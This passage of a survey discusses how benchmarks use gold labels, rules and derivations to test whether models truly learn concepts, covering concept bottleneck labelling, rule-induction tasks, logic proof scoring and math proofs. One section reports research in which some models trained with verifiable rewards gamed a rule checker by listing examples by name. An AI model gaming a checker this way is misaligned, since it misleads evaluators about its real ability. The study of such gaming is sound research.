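Random flips don't strictly satisfy the condition, though. A flip lowers the label when the concept is present and raises it when the concept is absent, so the signed error is correlated with the concept and with any activation that tracks it. Random flips are mostly harmless because they don't change which label is more likely. If an image has probability *p* of showing a concept and a quarter of all labels are flipped, the probability that its label is "present" is 0.25 + 0.5*p*, which is above one half exactly when *p* is. With enough data, the detector's scores become less extreme but its yes-or-no answers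 stay the same.

This tolerance of noise has limits. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even moderate annotation noise significantly reduces accuracy, interpretability and the benefit of interventions. The results may differ because a linear layer on a frozen network has little capacity to memorise individual wrong labels, while a full network has more.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest using the average correlation to rank labelling models. They prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion because it had the lowest average at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. But the order is reversed in the oracle results, where Grounding DINO scored 4%, CLIP 54% and DINOv3 78%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model with Grounding DINO's labels also used a different training method. Even so, such small differences in average correlation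 are a weak basis for choosing a labelling model.

### Machine-made labels on photographs

Elements is a hard test for these labelling models, which learned from natural photographs rather than geometric shapes on a white background. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to this difference. However, they found significant correlations between label errors and activations for all three models on CUB too, where they checked 50 concepts. Some of the apparent errors may come from CUB's own labels, which Saralajew and colleagues found often contradict what the photograph shows.

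Debole and colleagues compared surrogate labels with human annotations on CUB and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "wavy hair". They included Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn objects, for comparison. The table gives average precision and recall.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
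| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models did better on photographs than on drawings in nearly every comparison, which supports the objection to Elements. But their labels for faces still differed greatly from the human labels, and the high scores on birds may be misleading. The prompt for LLaVA, a vision-language model, named each image's class, which for a bird is its species. LLaVA could therefore have answered from general knowledge of the species without finding the feature in the photograph. Grounding DINO may also have benefited from class information if it checked each image only for concepts on its class's list.

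Another vision-language model, InternVL3, scored much lower on CUB. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports average accuracies of 47% for colours, 50% for patterns and 31% for shapes. Within the colour category, accuracy ranged from 85% for the eyes to 29% for the upperparts. A labelling model's average accuracy can therefore hide concepts that the model mostly gets wrong.

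A later paper, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), measured how training on surrogate labels affects models. It also tested a compromise that needs gold concept labels for only 340 images. The method predicts a new image's concepts from labelled images with similar CLIP encodings, and requests labels for the concepts it is least certain about. The skin images show seven types of lesion, which serve as the concepts, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

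| Source of concept labels | CelebA: label F1 | CelebA: concept F1 | CUB: label F1 | CUB: concept F1 | Skin: label F1 | Skin: concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels for all images | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| CLIP (label-free method) | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gold labels for 340 images | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

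The CelebA results, which come from real photographs, show the same pattern as Elements. The task is to predict each person's recorded gender, and the models with machine-made labels did this slightly better than the one with gold labels, despite having much worse concepts. On the skin images, both their labels and their concepts were poor. A detector that always output "absent" would have a concept F1 between 0.4 and 0.5, so a score of 0.42 suggests that these models had learned almost nothing about the lesion types.

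On all three datasets, concept F1 was higher with 340 labelled images than with either source of surrogate labels. The CUB result needs some caution, because a system can do well on CUB's gold concepts just by recognising the species. Much of the improvement seems to come from the gold labels rather than the method. When the researchers used DINOv3 encodings instead of CLIP encodings, a simple linear classifier trained on a similar number of labelled images did about as well on the faces and the skin lesions.

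## Gold rules for testing whether a model has found the concept

The models in the previous experiments had to recognise stripes, beaks or digits in an image. In *concept induction*, a model receives the facts about each example, sees which examples belong to an unknown concept, and must state one rule that separates them from the rest. With a gold rule, a tester can check whether the model found that rule or another rule that fits the examples.

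Suppose the objects are shapes, some of them joined by arrows, and the gold rule is "round, with an arrow to something". The model sees two small worlds:

- World 1 has round shapes *a* and *b* and squares *c* and *d*, with arrows from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *d*. Only *a* belongs to the concept.
- World 2 has a round shape *e* and a square *f*, with an arrow from *e* to *f*. Only *e* belongs.

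World 3, which is not shown to the model, has two round shapes, *g* and *h*, and a square, *k*, with an arrow from *h* to *k*. The table shows the objects that each of three rules picks out.

| Rule | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold rule: round, with an arrow to something | *a* | *e* | *h* |
| List: it is *a* or *e* | *a* | *e* | none |
| Case split: it has an arrow to something that has an arrow of its own; or nothing in this world does, and it is round | *a* | *e* | *g*, *h* |

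All three rules fit every label in the first two worlds. The list fails in world 3 because it covers no new objects. The case split fails because it treats worlds 1 and 2 separately, and its condition for world 2 is too loose.

### Listing the cases by name

A model can answer with a list whenever its answer may name objects. SLR-Bench, which *SLR* (2025) introduced, allows such answers. Each task gives facts about trains and their cars and labels some trains eastbound and others westbound. The model writes a logic rule, and a program accepts it if the rule and the facts together classify every train labeled eastbound, and no train labeled westbound, as eastbound.

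Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some models pass this check without finding a pattern. On one task, GPT-5 Mini stated that train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound, and so on up to train9. On another, GPT-5 wrote what looks like a rule, but it classifies a train as eastbound if it has any of several cars listed by name.

The researchers detect both kinds of list without a gold rule by renaming the trains and cars, keeping their colours and other properties, and checking the same answer again. The rule "has a red car" still works after the renaming, but a rule about train0 fails because train0 no longer exists.

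The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the first check but failed the second, and GPT-5 Nano gave 368. GPT-5 Mini gave more of these answers when it reasoned for longer, with none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 83 at its highest. On the 250 hardest tasks, Nano found a real rule for 3% and listed cases instead for 74%, so the first check alone would have given it a score of about 77%.

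Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model gets a reward whenever a program accepts its answer. None of the models they believe were trained without this method produced lists. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models trained with the method produced no lists either.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one for passing the original check and the other for passing the check after renaming. From about step 250, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score after renaming levelled off, leaving a final gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. This is one pair of runs on one type of task, but it shows that rewarding fit alone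 can teach a model to list cases.

The renaming test detects only rules that depend on names. The case split in the table mentions no names, so it would pass the test and still fail in world 3.

### Building a problem around a gold formula

Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, presents a benchmark that rules out lists of names altogether. Models answer in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about some or all objects, and the permitted vocabulary contains no object names. It has two properties, *P* and *Q*, and two relations, *R* and *S*. If *P* means "round" and *R* means "has an arrow to", the gold rule in the example is

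$$P(x) \land \exists y\, R(x, y),$$

where ∃*y* means "there is some *y*". Each problem consists of several worlds of 5 to 12 objects. In the main task, the generator makes a problem as follows:

1. It chooses a gold formula. The pool comes from about 200 templates, which the generator varies by exchanging properties, relations and the direction of relations. Quotas prevent any one type of formula from dominating.
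2. It generates random worlds and computes the labels from the gold formula. It keeps a world only if the labels rule out at least one rival formula that fitted all the earlier worlds. The pool of about 1,500 rivals includes simple formulas, altered copies of gold formulas and more complex alternatives.
3. It rejects the problem if a trivial answer fits every world. Trivial answers include a single property or relation, a part of the gold formula, and any formula without "some" or "every".

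The worlds are finite, so a program can check an answer exactly by evaluating it for every object. It doesn't need to compare the answer with the gold formula.

Batzoglou measures the size of a formula by counting the nodes in its syntax tree, with one node for each logical operator, predicate and variable. The gold rule in the example has 8 nodes, and the case split has 29 when written out in full. An answer counts as near the gold size if it has at most one more node than the gold formula, and as bloated if it has over 25 more.

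The benchmark has three tasks:

- *Full observation* (375 problems) shows all the facts. The formula must match every label in every world.
- *Contrastive induction* (200 problems) has YES worlds and NO worlds. The formula must match every label in each YES world and get at least one label wrong in each NO world.
- *Existential completion* (200 problems) hides a fifth of the facts about one or both relations. The formula is valid if, for each world, there is some way to fill in the hidden facts that makes it match every label.

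In the first task, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 fitted the labels almost equally often, in 43.5% and 43.7% of problems respectively. Excluding bloated answers, the figures are 32.0% and 19.5%. On one problem, the gold formula has 15 nodes and requires that whenever *S* relates *x* to an object, *S* also relates that object to something with property *Q*. GPT-5.4 returned exactly this formula, while GPT-5.2 returned a 70-node formula that also fitted. On another problem with a 15-node gold formula, GPT-5.2's answer had 370 nodes and branched on accidental features of the worlds.

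### New worlds labelled by the gold formula

A long formula could still express the right concept clumsily. To check for this, Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each full-observation problem, labelled them with the gold formula, and tested the answers that had fitted the original worlds. A formula matches a new world only if it classifies every object in it correctly. For contrastive problems, the test uses three new YES worlds. The table gives the share of new worlds matched.

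| Model | Full observation: near gold size | Full observation: longer | Contrastive: near gold size | Contrastive: longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.6% | 30.4% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.6% | 56.9% | 14.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 20.6% | 11.0% | 4.7% |

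Under full observation, GPT-5.4's answers that were close in size to the gold formula matched 92.6% of new worlds, while its longer answers matched 24.8%. Most of the longer formulas therefore fit the given worlds without capturing the concept.

Part of this difference is automatic, because an exact copy of the gold formula matches every new world. The long answers might also come from harder problems. Batzoglou therefore compared answers from different models to the same problem and left out exact copies. Compact formulas matched 86.9% of new worlds and bloated ones 12.5%, and the compact formula did better on 92% of the problems. Some of the compact formulas may still be the gold formula written differently, but a model that gives one of these has found the concept.

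### More search against the same labels

Newer models fit the labels much more often. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests them on 64 difficult full-observation problems, using a program that helps the model search. In each of up to six rounds, the program checks the model's formula on every object, tries to repair its errors, keeps the best version so far and shows the model the remaining errors. Neither the model nor the program has access to the gold formula or the new worlds.

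With this feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol fitted 57 problems (89.1%) but matched every new world in only 21 (32.8%). When it received the original prompt repeatedly without feedback, it fitted 50 (78.1%) and matched every new world in 19 (29.7%). The feedback therefore mostly added formulas that fit the original problem but failed on at least one new world.

A fitting formula's size relative to the gold formula was again a good guide to whether it would match new worlds. Every fitting formula no larger than the gold one matched all the new worlds, compared with at most 1.7% of those more than 25 nodes larger. But when two answers to the same problem were both larger than the gold formula, the shorter one did no better on new worlds.

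An automatic simplifier had a similarly small effect. On the 64 problems, it reduced the average size of fitting formulas from 128 to 98 nodes without changing their labels on the given worlds, but the share that matched all the new worlds rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%. Batzoglou's earlier conclusion that compactness signals a stable concept therefore seems to hold only when a formula is about as small as the gold one, and someone without the gold formula doesn't know how small that is.

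### Problems that allow several good answers

The contrastive results look much worse. GPT-5.4 solved 79.0% of the contrastive problems, but even its answers near the gold size matched only 12.1% of new YES worlds. Much of this is due to how the generator builds these problems.

In the earlier example, the generator might choose YES worlds in which every round shape has an arrow, so that the simpler rule "round" fits as well as the gold rule. It then adds a NO world whose labels mark every round shape as belonging to the concept, although one has no arrow. The simpler rule matches this NO world exactly, so it is wrong. The generator chooses YES worlds that two to four such rules fit, so that the NO worlds can eliminate them. But any other rule that fits the YES worlds also passes if it makes even one mistake in each NO world.

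In one problem, the gold formula has 18 nodes and describes a pattern involving *S*. GPT-5.2 answered "*x* has property *Q* or is related by *R* to something", and Grok 4 gave the same answer with *P* in place of *Q*. Both formulas have 8 nodes and are correct under the task's definition, although they classify some possible objects differently. The problem gives no reason to prefer the gold formula to these shorter rules, so a low score on new worlds mainly shows that the problem didn't contain enough information to identify the author's rule. It isn't good evidence that the models reasoned badly.

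Reasoning shortcuts in perception involve the same difficulty, but with formulas, more data can never rule out all the rivals. For example, "the gold rule holds, or the world contains more than a thousand objects" fits any set of small worlds that the gold rule fits. A benchmark must therefore also rely on a preference for simple rules, and its worlds must rule out the simple rival formulas. Unlike the contrastive problems, the full-observation problems rule these out fairly well, since most answers near the gold size agree with the gold formula on new worlds.

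For the same reason, the gold formula is a reference and not the only right answer. Batzoglou doesn't claim it is the shortest formula that fits. In one full-observation problem, the gold formula has 20 nodes and uses *R*, while three models found formulas of 12 or 13 nodes that use *S* and fit every label. A scorer that accepted only the gold formula would have marked these answers wrong, even though they are reasonable inferences from the data.

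Hidden facts also make it easier for weak rules to pass. In one existential-completion problem, the gold formula requires *x* to lack *P* and to be related by *R* to something with *P* but without *Q*. Five models dropped the condition on the second object, but their answers were still valid because the missing facts could be filled in to suit them. Across the whole task, 93.5% of GPT-5.4's answers were valid, but only 64.0% were both valid and within 25 nodes of the gold size.

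The gold formula helps diagnose errors even when it isn't the only right answer. Batzoglou examined GPT-5.2's 74 invalid or bloated answers to existential-completion problems whose gold formula contains "every". In 81% of them, the model used only "some". For instance, a rule that all of an object's neighbours must meet a condition became a rule that at least one neighbour must. A check for fit would have shown only that the invalid answers were wrong.

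### Correct grids and stated rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) uses coloured grids instead of logical formulas for concept induction. Each task shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. A correct output grid is weaker evidence that the solver has found the rule than a correct formula would be, because the solver may have used a different rule that gives the same result on this grid.

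*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) tests each concept in many forms. Each of its 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count", has ten handmade tasks with three test grids per task. The rationale is that only success on many variants of a concept is evidence that a system grasps it well enough to generalise.

A more direct approach is to ask the model for its rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), models had to give both the output grid and a description in words of the transformation. The researchers scored the grids by exact match and judged by hand whether each rule captured the intended abstraction. This separates a model that found the concept from one that reached the same grid by another rule. The stated rules almost always agreed with the grids the models produced, whether or not the grids were correct,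 though a model could in principle state one rule and follow another. The main drawback is that people have to judge rules written in ordinary language, while a program can check a logical formula.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade tasks with programs. Each program has three parts: a layout that draws the scene, a selector that picks objects and an action that changes them. For example, one layout has a yellow rectangle and red markers. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the task is about "inside and outside". A selector that picks objects above a reference object makes the task about "above and below".

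The program is the gold rule, and it can generate as many examples as a tester wants. The released set has 1,600 tasks, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. Three examples may not be enough to identify the rule, so the researchers reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% of initial tasks that had inconsistently applied rules or ambiguous examples. An independent annotator then assigned one of the 16 concepts to each task and chose the intended one in 96.75% of cases. This is good evidence that people can recognise the concepts, although some tasks involve more than one, such as counting the objects inside a container.

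The larger number of test grids changes the results considerably. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model tested, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of tasks but all ten in only 23.17%. Faulty tasks are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because in 68.88% of tasks at least one tested model solved every grid.

Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to apply a rule consistently, but the scores don't distinguish a wrong rule from an occasional error in applying the right one. A model with the right rule but a 10% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Asking for the rule as well as the grids would help separate these cases.

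Another experiment suggests that three examples are often too few for a small model to learn the rule. The researchers trained an 18-million-parameter network from scratch on each task's three examples, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of tasks. When they used the programs to generate 24 examples per task and retrained the network, it solved all ten in 58.3% of tasks, more than any of the large pretrained models, which had seen only three examples.

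The researchers also used the programs to test which similarities between tasks Qwen3.5-27B represents internally. They compared the model's activations for pairs of tasks and measured how often two tasks with the same label were closer together than two with different labels, where chance is 50%. In the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73.4% for the action, such as recolouring or moving, and 64.5% for the benchmark's concept. The activations reflect what happens to the objects more than ideas such as "inside and outside". The researchers note that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses these groupings to solve the tasks.

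## Gold derivations in synthetic logic problems

In concept induction, a model has to find a rule. In a deduction problem, it receives the rules and has to apply them, and the task label is usually just "true" or "false". A model that reasons correctly on a share *r* of the items and guesses on the rest has an expected score of

$$r + \frac{1-r}{2},$$

so a score of 80% can mean correct reasoning on only 60% of the items. A third possible answer, "uncertain", makes guessing less rewarding, but mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose the premises state that Pip is a bird and that no bird is cold-blooded, and the question is "True or false: Pip is not cold-blooded?" A model that overlooks both negations concludes that Pip is cold-blooded, takes the question to be asking exactly that, and correctly answers "true".

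### Writing the proof before the question

Proving the answer to a finished question can be hard, but a program that starts with the proof gets it for free. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, took this approach with PrOntoQA, a generator of logic questions that works as follows:

1. It draws a small hierarchy of 3 to 10 concepts, such as wren, bird and animal, and gives some of them a property, such as having feathers.
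2. It assigns an individual to one concept and climbs the hierarchy, one inference per level, until the proof has the required number of steps.
3. It turns the hierarchy into premises in simple English, and the proof into a gold chain of sentences.
4. It asks about either the conclusion or its negation, with equal probability, so that half of the labels are "true".

Every inference uses modus ponens. For example, if Pip is a wren and every wren is a bird, then Pip is a bird. Each question has only one proof because the hierarchy never branches. Invented words such as "wumpus" usually replace the real concepts so a model can't answer from general knowledge.

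These precautions still left a shortcut. If the question was whether Sally is a vertebrate, only one premise mentioned vertebrates, so a model could get the label by checking whether that premise contained "not". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, predicted the labels of such questions almost perfectly. Saparov and He therefore added a distracting premise to each question, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", which gives an unrelated concept the opposite property.

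### Scoring the steps of a proof

The sentences are simple enough for a parser to translate a model's answer back into logic. The scoring program then classifies each step in three ways:

- *Validity.* A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules that the gold proofs use. It is broadly valid if it needs one further rule, which combines "every wren is a bird" and "every bird has feathers" into "every wren has feathers". Any other step is invalid.
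- *Size.* A step is atomic if it takes a single inference, and non-atomic if it skips an intermediate conclusion.
- *Direction.* A step is misleading if it starts from the gold proof but leads to a statement outside it.

A step that is strictly valid, atomic and on the gold path is *canonical*. Saparov and He count a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. Their four accuracies differ in which steps are acceptable. *Strict* accuracy allows only canonical steps. *Skip* accuracy also allows non-atomic steps, *broad* accuracy also allows broadly valid ones, and *valid* accuracy allows any step that is strictly or broadly valid. Steps outside the path from premises to conclusion don't affect the result, so a proof counted as correct may contain invalid steps.

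For an example, take four premises: Pip is a wren, every wren is a bird, every bird has feathers, and every bird lays eggs. The question is whether Pip has feathers. Here are three answers that all end with "true":

- *Gold derivation.* Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers.
- *Detour.* Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird, so Pip lays eggs. Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers.
- *Invalid step.* Pip is a wren. Everything with feathers is a wren, so Pip has feathers.

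| Answer | Label | Exact match with gold | Strict | Skip | Broad | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold derivation | right | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Detour | right | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Invalid step | right | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass |

Exact matching marks the detour as wrong because it contains one extra sentence, although every step in it is valid. The remark about eggs does not affect the four accuracies, because a canonical path reaches the conclusion without it.

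The third answer passes two of the measures because the scoring program ignores the reason the model gave. According to the published pseudocode, the program checks only whether each sentence follows from the premises and the accepted earlier sentences in any number of steps. "Pip has feathers" follows from "Pip is a wren" in two steps, so the program treats it as a non-atomic step rather than the result of a fallacy. A model could pass the skip and valid measures by stating the right conclusion without any argument.

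Across 48 experiments, Saparov and He found that label accuracy agreed poorly with strict and broad accuracy but much better with skip and valid accuracy. They concluded that label accuracy is an appropriate measure of reasoning. But some of this agreement is built into the measures, because a model that states the right conclusion will nearly always give the right label as well.

Strict accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can reject a valid proof when a question has more than one. Suppose the premises also state that every wren is a songbird and that every songbird has feathers. The route through "songbird" is just as short as the route through "bird". If the benchmark stores only the "bird" route, strict accuracy rejects the other because "Pip is a songbird" isn't in the gold proof. PrOntoQA avoids this problem because its hierarchies never branch. A benchmark whose premises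 allow several proofs has to store several derivations, as HOLogicBench does, or use a measure that accepts any valid route.

### Early failures and newer models

In September 2022, Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT on 400 questions per experiment. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance. It did well on one-step and three-step proofs, but on five-step proofs its accuracy fell to chance when the premises came in the reverse order of the proof. It did better on questions that agreed with real-world facts, and its accuracy on those didn't drop between three and five steps.

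On five-step questions with invented words, about 93% of the model's steps were strictly valid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the gold path was usually a valid step in the wrong direction. In one question, the model had to determine whether Alex is hot. It derived that Alex is a dumpus, and one premise was that no dumpus is hot. But the model used another premise, that dumpuses are vumpuses, and kept inferring broader categories until no premise applied. It then made up a premise and gave the wrong label. Worked examples of searching and backtracking raised valid proof accuracy only from 54.5% to 55%.

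Newer models rarely get these labels wrong. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) gave five of them 200 five-step questions with invented words. When asked only for a label, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash answered every question correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 76% right, and 98% when it wrote out its reasoning first. These scores suggest that poor planning no longer causes models to answer incorrectly on questions of this length. They are based only on labels, so they don't measure how direct or valid the derivations were.

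### JustLogic and its proof trees

PrOntoQA tests one form of inference, while *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines seven. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested vision-language models.) The problems in *JustLogic* use propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "if".

The generator builds each proof backwards from its conclusion. It samples a conclusion, say *c*, and an argument form that can establish it, such as disjunctive syllogism, which derives *c* from "*b* or *c*" and "not *b*". To lengthen the proof, the generator adds an argument for one of these premises. For instance, "not *b*" follows by modus ponens from "*a*" and "if *a*, then not *b*". The model then receives only the three premises "*b* or *c*", "*a*" and "if *a*, then not *b*", and must derive "not *b*". The generator repeats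 this extension step until the proof tree contains the required number of arguments.

It then replaces the letters with sentences from a database of about a million generic facts, such as "relics are artifacts", and varies the wording of the connectives. The statement to judge is the argument's conclusion (true), the conclusion's negation (false), or another sentence on the same topic that the argument doesn't use (uncertain). The combinations of facts rarely make sense in the real world, so general knowledge is little help. Without the premises, GPT-4 got 33.7% of the labels right, about the same as guessing among the three.

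The released set has 7,000 items, with 1,000 for each proof size from 1 to 7. Each item comes with its premises, statement, label and complete proof tree. Proof size is the number of arguments in the tree, which can be much larger than the number on its longest branch. Of the 1,000 items of size 7, only 21 are unbroken chains of seven arguments, and the longest chain averages 4.67 arguments. The trees also make it possible to compare accuracy by argument type. Among items of the same size, models were about 10 points less accurate when the proof contained reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a claim because it leads to a contradiction, and about 6 points more accurate when it contained modus ponens.

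Chen and colleagues have the trees but base their main scores on labels alone. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%, and 18 human participants, who answered seven questions each, averaged 73.0%. Yet a rule that involves no reasoning scores 79.6%, which is better than the human average and seven of the ten models. The rule works because of how the generator makes "uncertain" items. A true or false statement always repeats or negates something in the text, but an "uncertain" statement doesn't appear among the premises. "Uncertain" statements are also less likely to have a lead-in such as "The claim that … holds true". This doesn't prove that the models used the shortcut, but a tester could investigate by asking for derivations and checking how many of the right labels came with a proof.

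### Proofs that a program can check

ProofGrid, the benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, scores the proof itself. Its problems use meaningless symbols and are mostly in propositional logic, with some about equations. For many problems, models use NDL, a proof language small enough to explain in a short prompt. The 15 tasks include writing a proof, finding errors in one, and restoring hidden or removed parts.

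ProofGrid checks proofs with a program that tolerates small notation slips and reports the first substantive error. An ordinary proof checker rejects any departure from the required notation, so it would give a good argument with a formatting slip the same score as nonsense. ProofGrid's more tolerant checking showed that models often chose a good strategy but made mistakes in carrying it out.

On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. The same three models scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems graded only on final answers. Models with similar answer scores can therefore differ greatly in their ability to write a proof, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for proofs instead of answers, because the problems differ too. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored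 22% and o4-mini 6%. Newer models do well on several of the basic tasks, but no model solves the most difficult ones.

Some models gave explanations that contradicted themselves, and some reversed a verdict partway through an answer. Even the best models often wrote proofs containing an inference that they rejected when the benchmark presented it on its own. So a model's ability to recognise bad steps is poor evidence that its own proofs contain none.

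### Do proof checkers make gold derivations unnecessary?

ProofGrid supports the objection that a benchmark with a good checker doesn't need gold derivations. In a formal language, a checker accepts any valid proof, including the route through "songbird" that strict accuracy would reject. The checker is enough if the claim is only that a model's proof is valid, but a tester may also want to know things that a checker can't establish from the model's answer.

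A gold derivation shows that a problem has a solution. If every model fails, as on ProofGrid's hardest tasks, the checker's rejections don't show whether the problem is hard or impossible. In propositional logic, one can instead check every combination of true and false to see whether the conclusion is ever false when the premises are true. This takes 2ⁿ cases for *n* basic statements, or about a billion for 30. For first-order logic, no procedure can decide every case.

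A gold derivation also gives an upper limit on the number of steps a problem requires, since the author may have missed a shorter proof. PrOntoQA's step counts are exact because each question has only one proof, but in a benchmark that allows many proofs per question, the stored count may overstate the difficulty.

Saparov and He's main finding, that models took valid steps in the wrong direction, depended on the gold derivation. A checker accepts a valid step such as "Alex is a dumpus, so Alex is a vumpus" whether or not it leads to the conclusion. A program can find the unused steps in a finished proof by tracing back from the conclusion, but a failed attempt never reaches the conclusion, so the tester needs the gold derivation to see where the model departed from it.

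The last use of a gold derivation is to check the benchmark's own label. If a checker accepts the derivation, the label follows from the premises, and nobody has to trust the generator. Chen and colleagues re-verified their labels this way.

None of these uses requires a model to reproduce the gold derivation. A benchmark can give credit for any proof the checker accepts and keep the gold derivation for diagnosing failures. This avoids penalising valid alternatives, if the checker can parse them.

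### Checking proofs in ordinary language

PrOntoQA's scoring program can read its answers because their sentences follow a small grammar. Freer text needs translating into logic first, and the translation can be wrong. Canoğlu and Qara limit the damage by checking each step separately:

1. A language model writes a proof in words, lists the premises or earlier steps that each step relies on, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain.
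2. The model translates each step and its supports into first-order logic. A theorem prover tests whether the step follows from those supports, and the system drops it if the prover finds no proof.
3. If the verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the statement, and then its negation, from the premises and the accepted steps. The system changes the verdict if either attempt succeeds.

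They tested this on PrOntoQA and three datasets that also allow the answer "uncertain". On those three, the prover accepted 93% of the steps, but the models often stopped too early. On ProverQA, whose problems take six to nine steps, the models answered "uncertain" to 47% of the questions that had a definite answer. These unfinished proofs averaged 4.9 steps, compared with 8.7 for proofs with a correct verdict of true or false. The prover accepted every step in 71% of the unfinished proofs and 75% of those with a correct verdict, so step validity was a poor indicator of whether a proof was complete.

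In one problem, the question is whether Bob is green. The gold proof derives in five steps that Bob is smart, furry, big, kind and therefore not green. Grok 4.3 derived that Bob is smart, which the prover accepted, and then stopped because it found no connection to being green. The gold proof shows that the model had completed the first of the five steps and that the next was to derive that Bob is furry.

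Across all four datasets, the third stage corrected 326 labels and changed 19 correct labels to incorrect ones. Average accuracy on ProverQA rose from 65.0% to 78.8%. Part of this improvement came from giving the prover a second attempt at the problem, since accuracy still reached 77.0% when the prover worked from the premises alone.

The prover's decisions about single steps need careful interpretation. It rejected only 2.8% of modus ponens steps but 21.5% of steps that combined several inferences, often because the model had left a support off its list. It also rejected steps that relied on unstated common knowledge. In one problem, it could not apply a rule about restaurants to Subway because no premise stated that Subway is a restaurant. Such a rejection shows that the written argument lacks a premise, which a human reader might reasonably supply.

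Acceptance also has limits, because the prover checks each step on the assumption that its listed supports are true. In the Subway problem, it accepted later steps that depended on the ones it had rejected. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts, 12.8% of the accepted steps relied on a rejected one. To know whether the conclusion is established, a tester has to trace the whole chain back to the premises.

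The most serious problem was contradictory translations. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the translated premises contradict each other, the prover can "prove" whatever it tries first. This happened in 69 of the 378 cases where the system changed a verdict. Because the prover always tried the statement itself first, all 69 became "true"; 41 were wrong and 28 happened to match the gold label. In one case, the model had translated "either … or" as allowing both options, although the intended meaning was exactly one. A benchmark that includes the formula behind each sentence would let a tester catch such mistranslations before running the prover.

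Canoğlu and Qara calculated what would happen on ProverQA if the system refused to change a verdict whenever the translated premises were contradictory. The share of changes that were correct would rise from 78.4% to 96.4%, but overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points, because 27 of the meaningless proofs from contradictory premises had produced the right label. Anyone choosing between the two versions by label accuracy would therefore pick the one that accepts such proofs.

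## Reference proofs in mathematics

A program can read a proof in PrOntoQA's small grammar, but most mathematical proofs mix formulas with ordinary language and may run to several pages. Mathematics benchmarks have long avoided this difficulty by asking for a number or a short expression, which a program can compare with the stored answer. This check is easy to run, leaves little room for dispute, and gives developers a ready-made reward for training. But Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, point out that many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer, and that a model can reach a correct final answer through a faulty argument.

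### Right answers from incomplete arguments

Suppose the task is to find the largest constant *C* for which

$$a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$$

holds for all positive *a* and *b*. Trying *a* = *b* = 1 gives 2 ≥ *C*, so *C* can't be larger than 2. A model that stops there and answers "2" is right, but it has tried only one pair of numbers. It still has to show that 2 works for every pair, for example by noting that *a* + *b* − 2√(*ab*) equals (√*a* − √*b*)², which is never negative.

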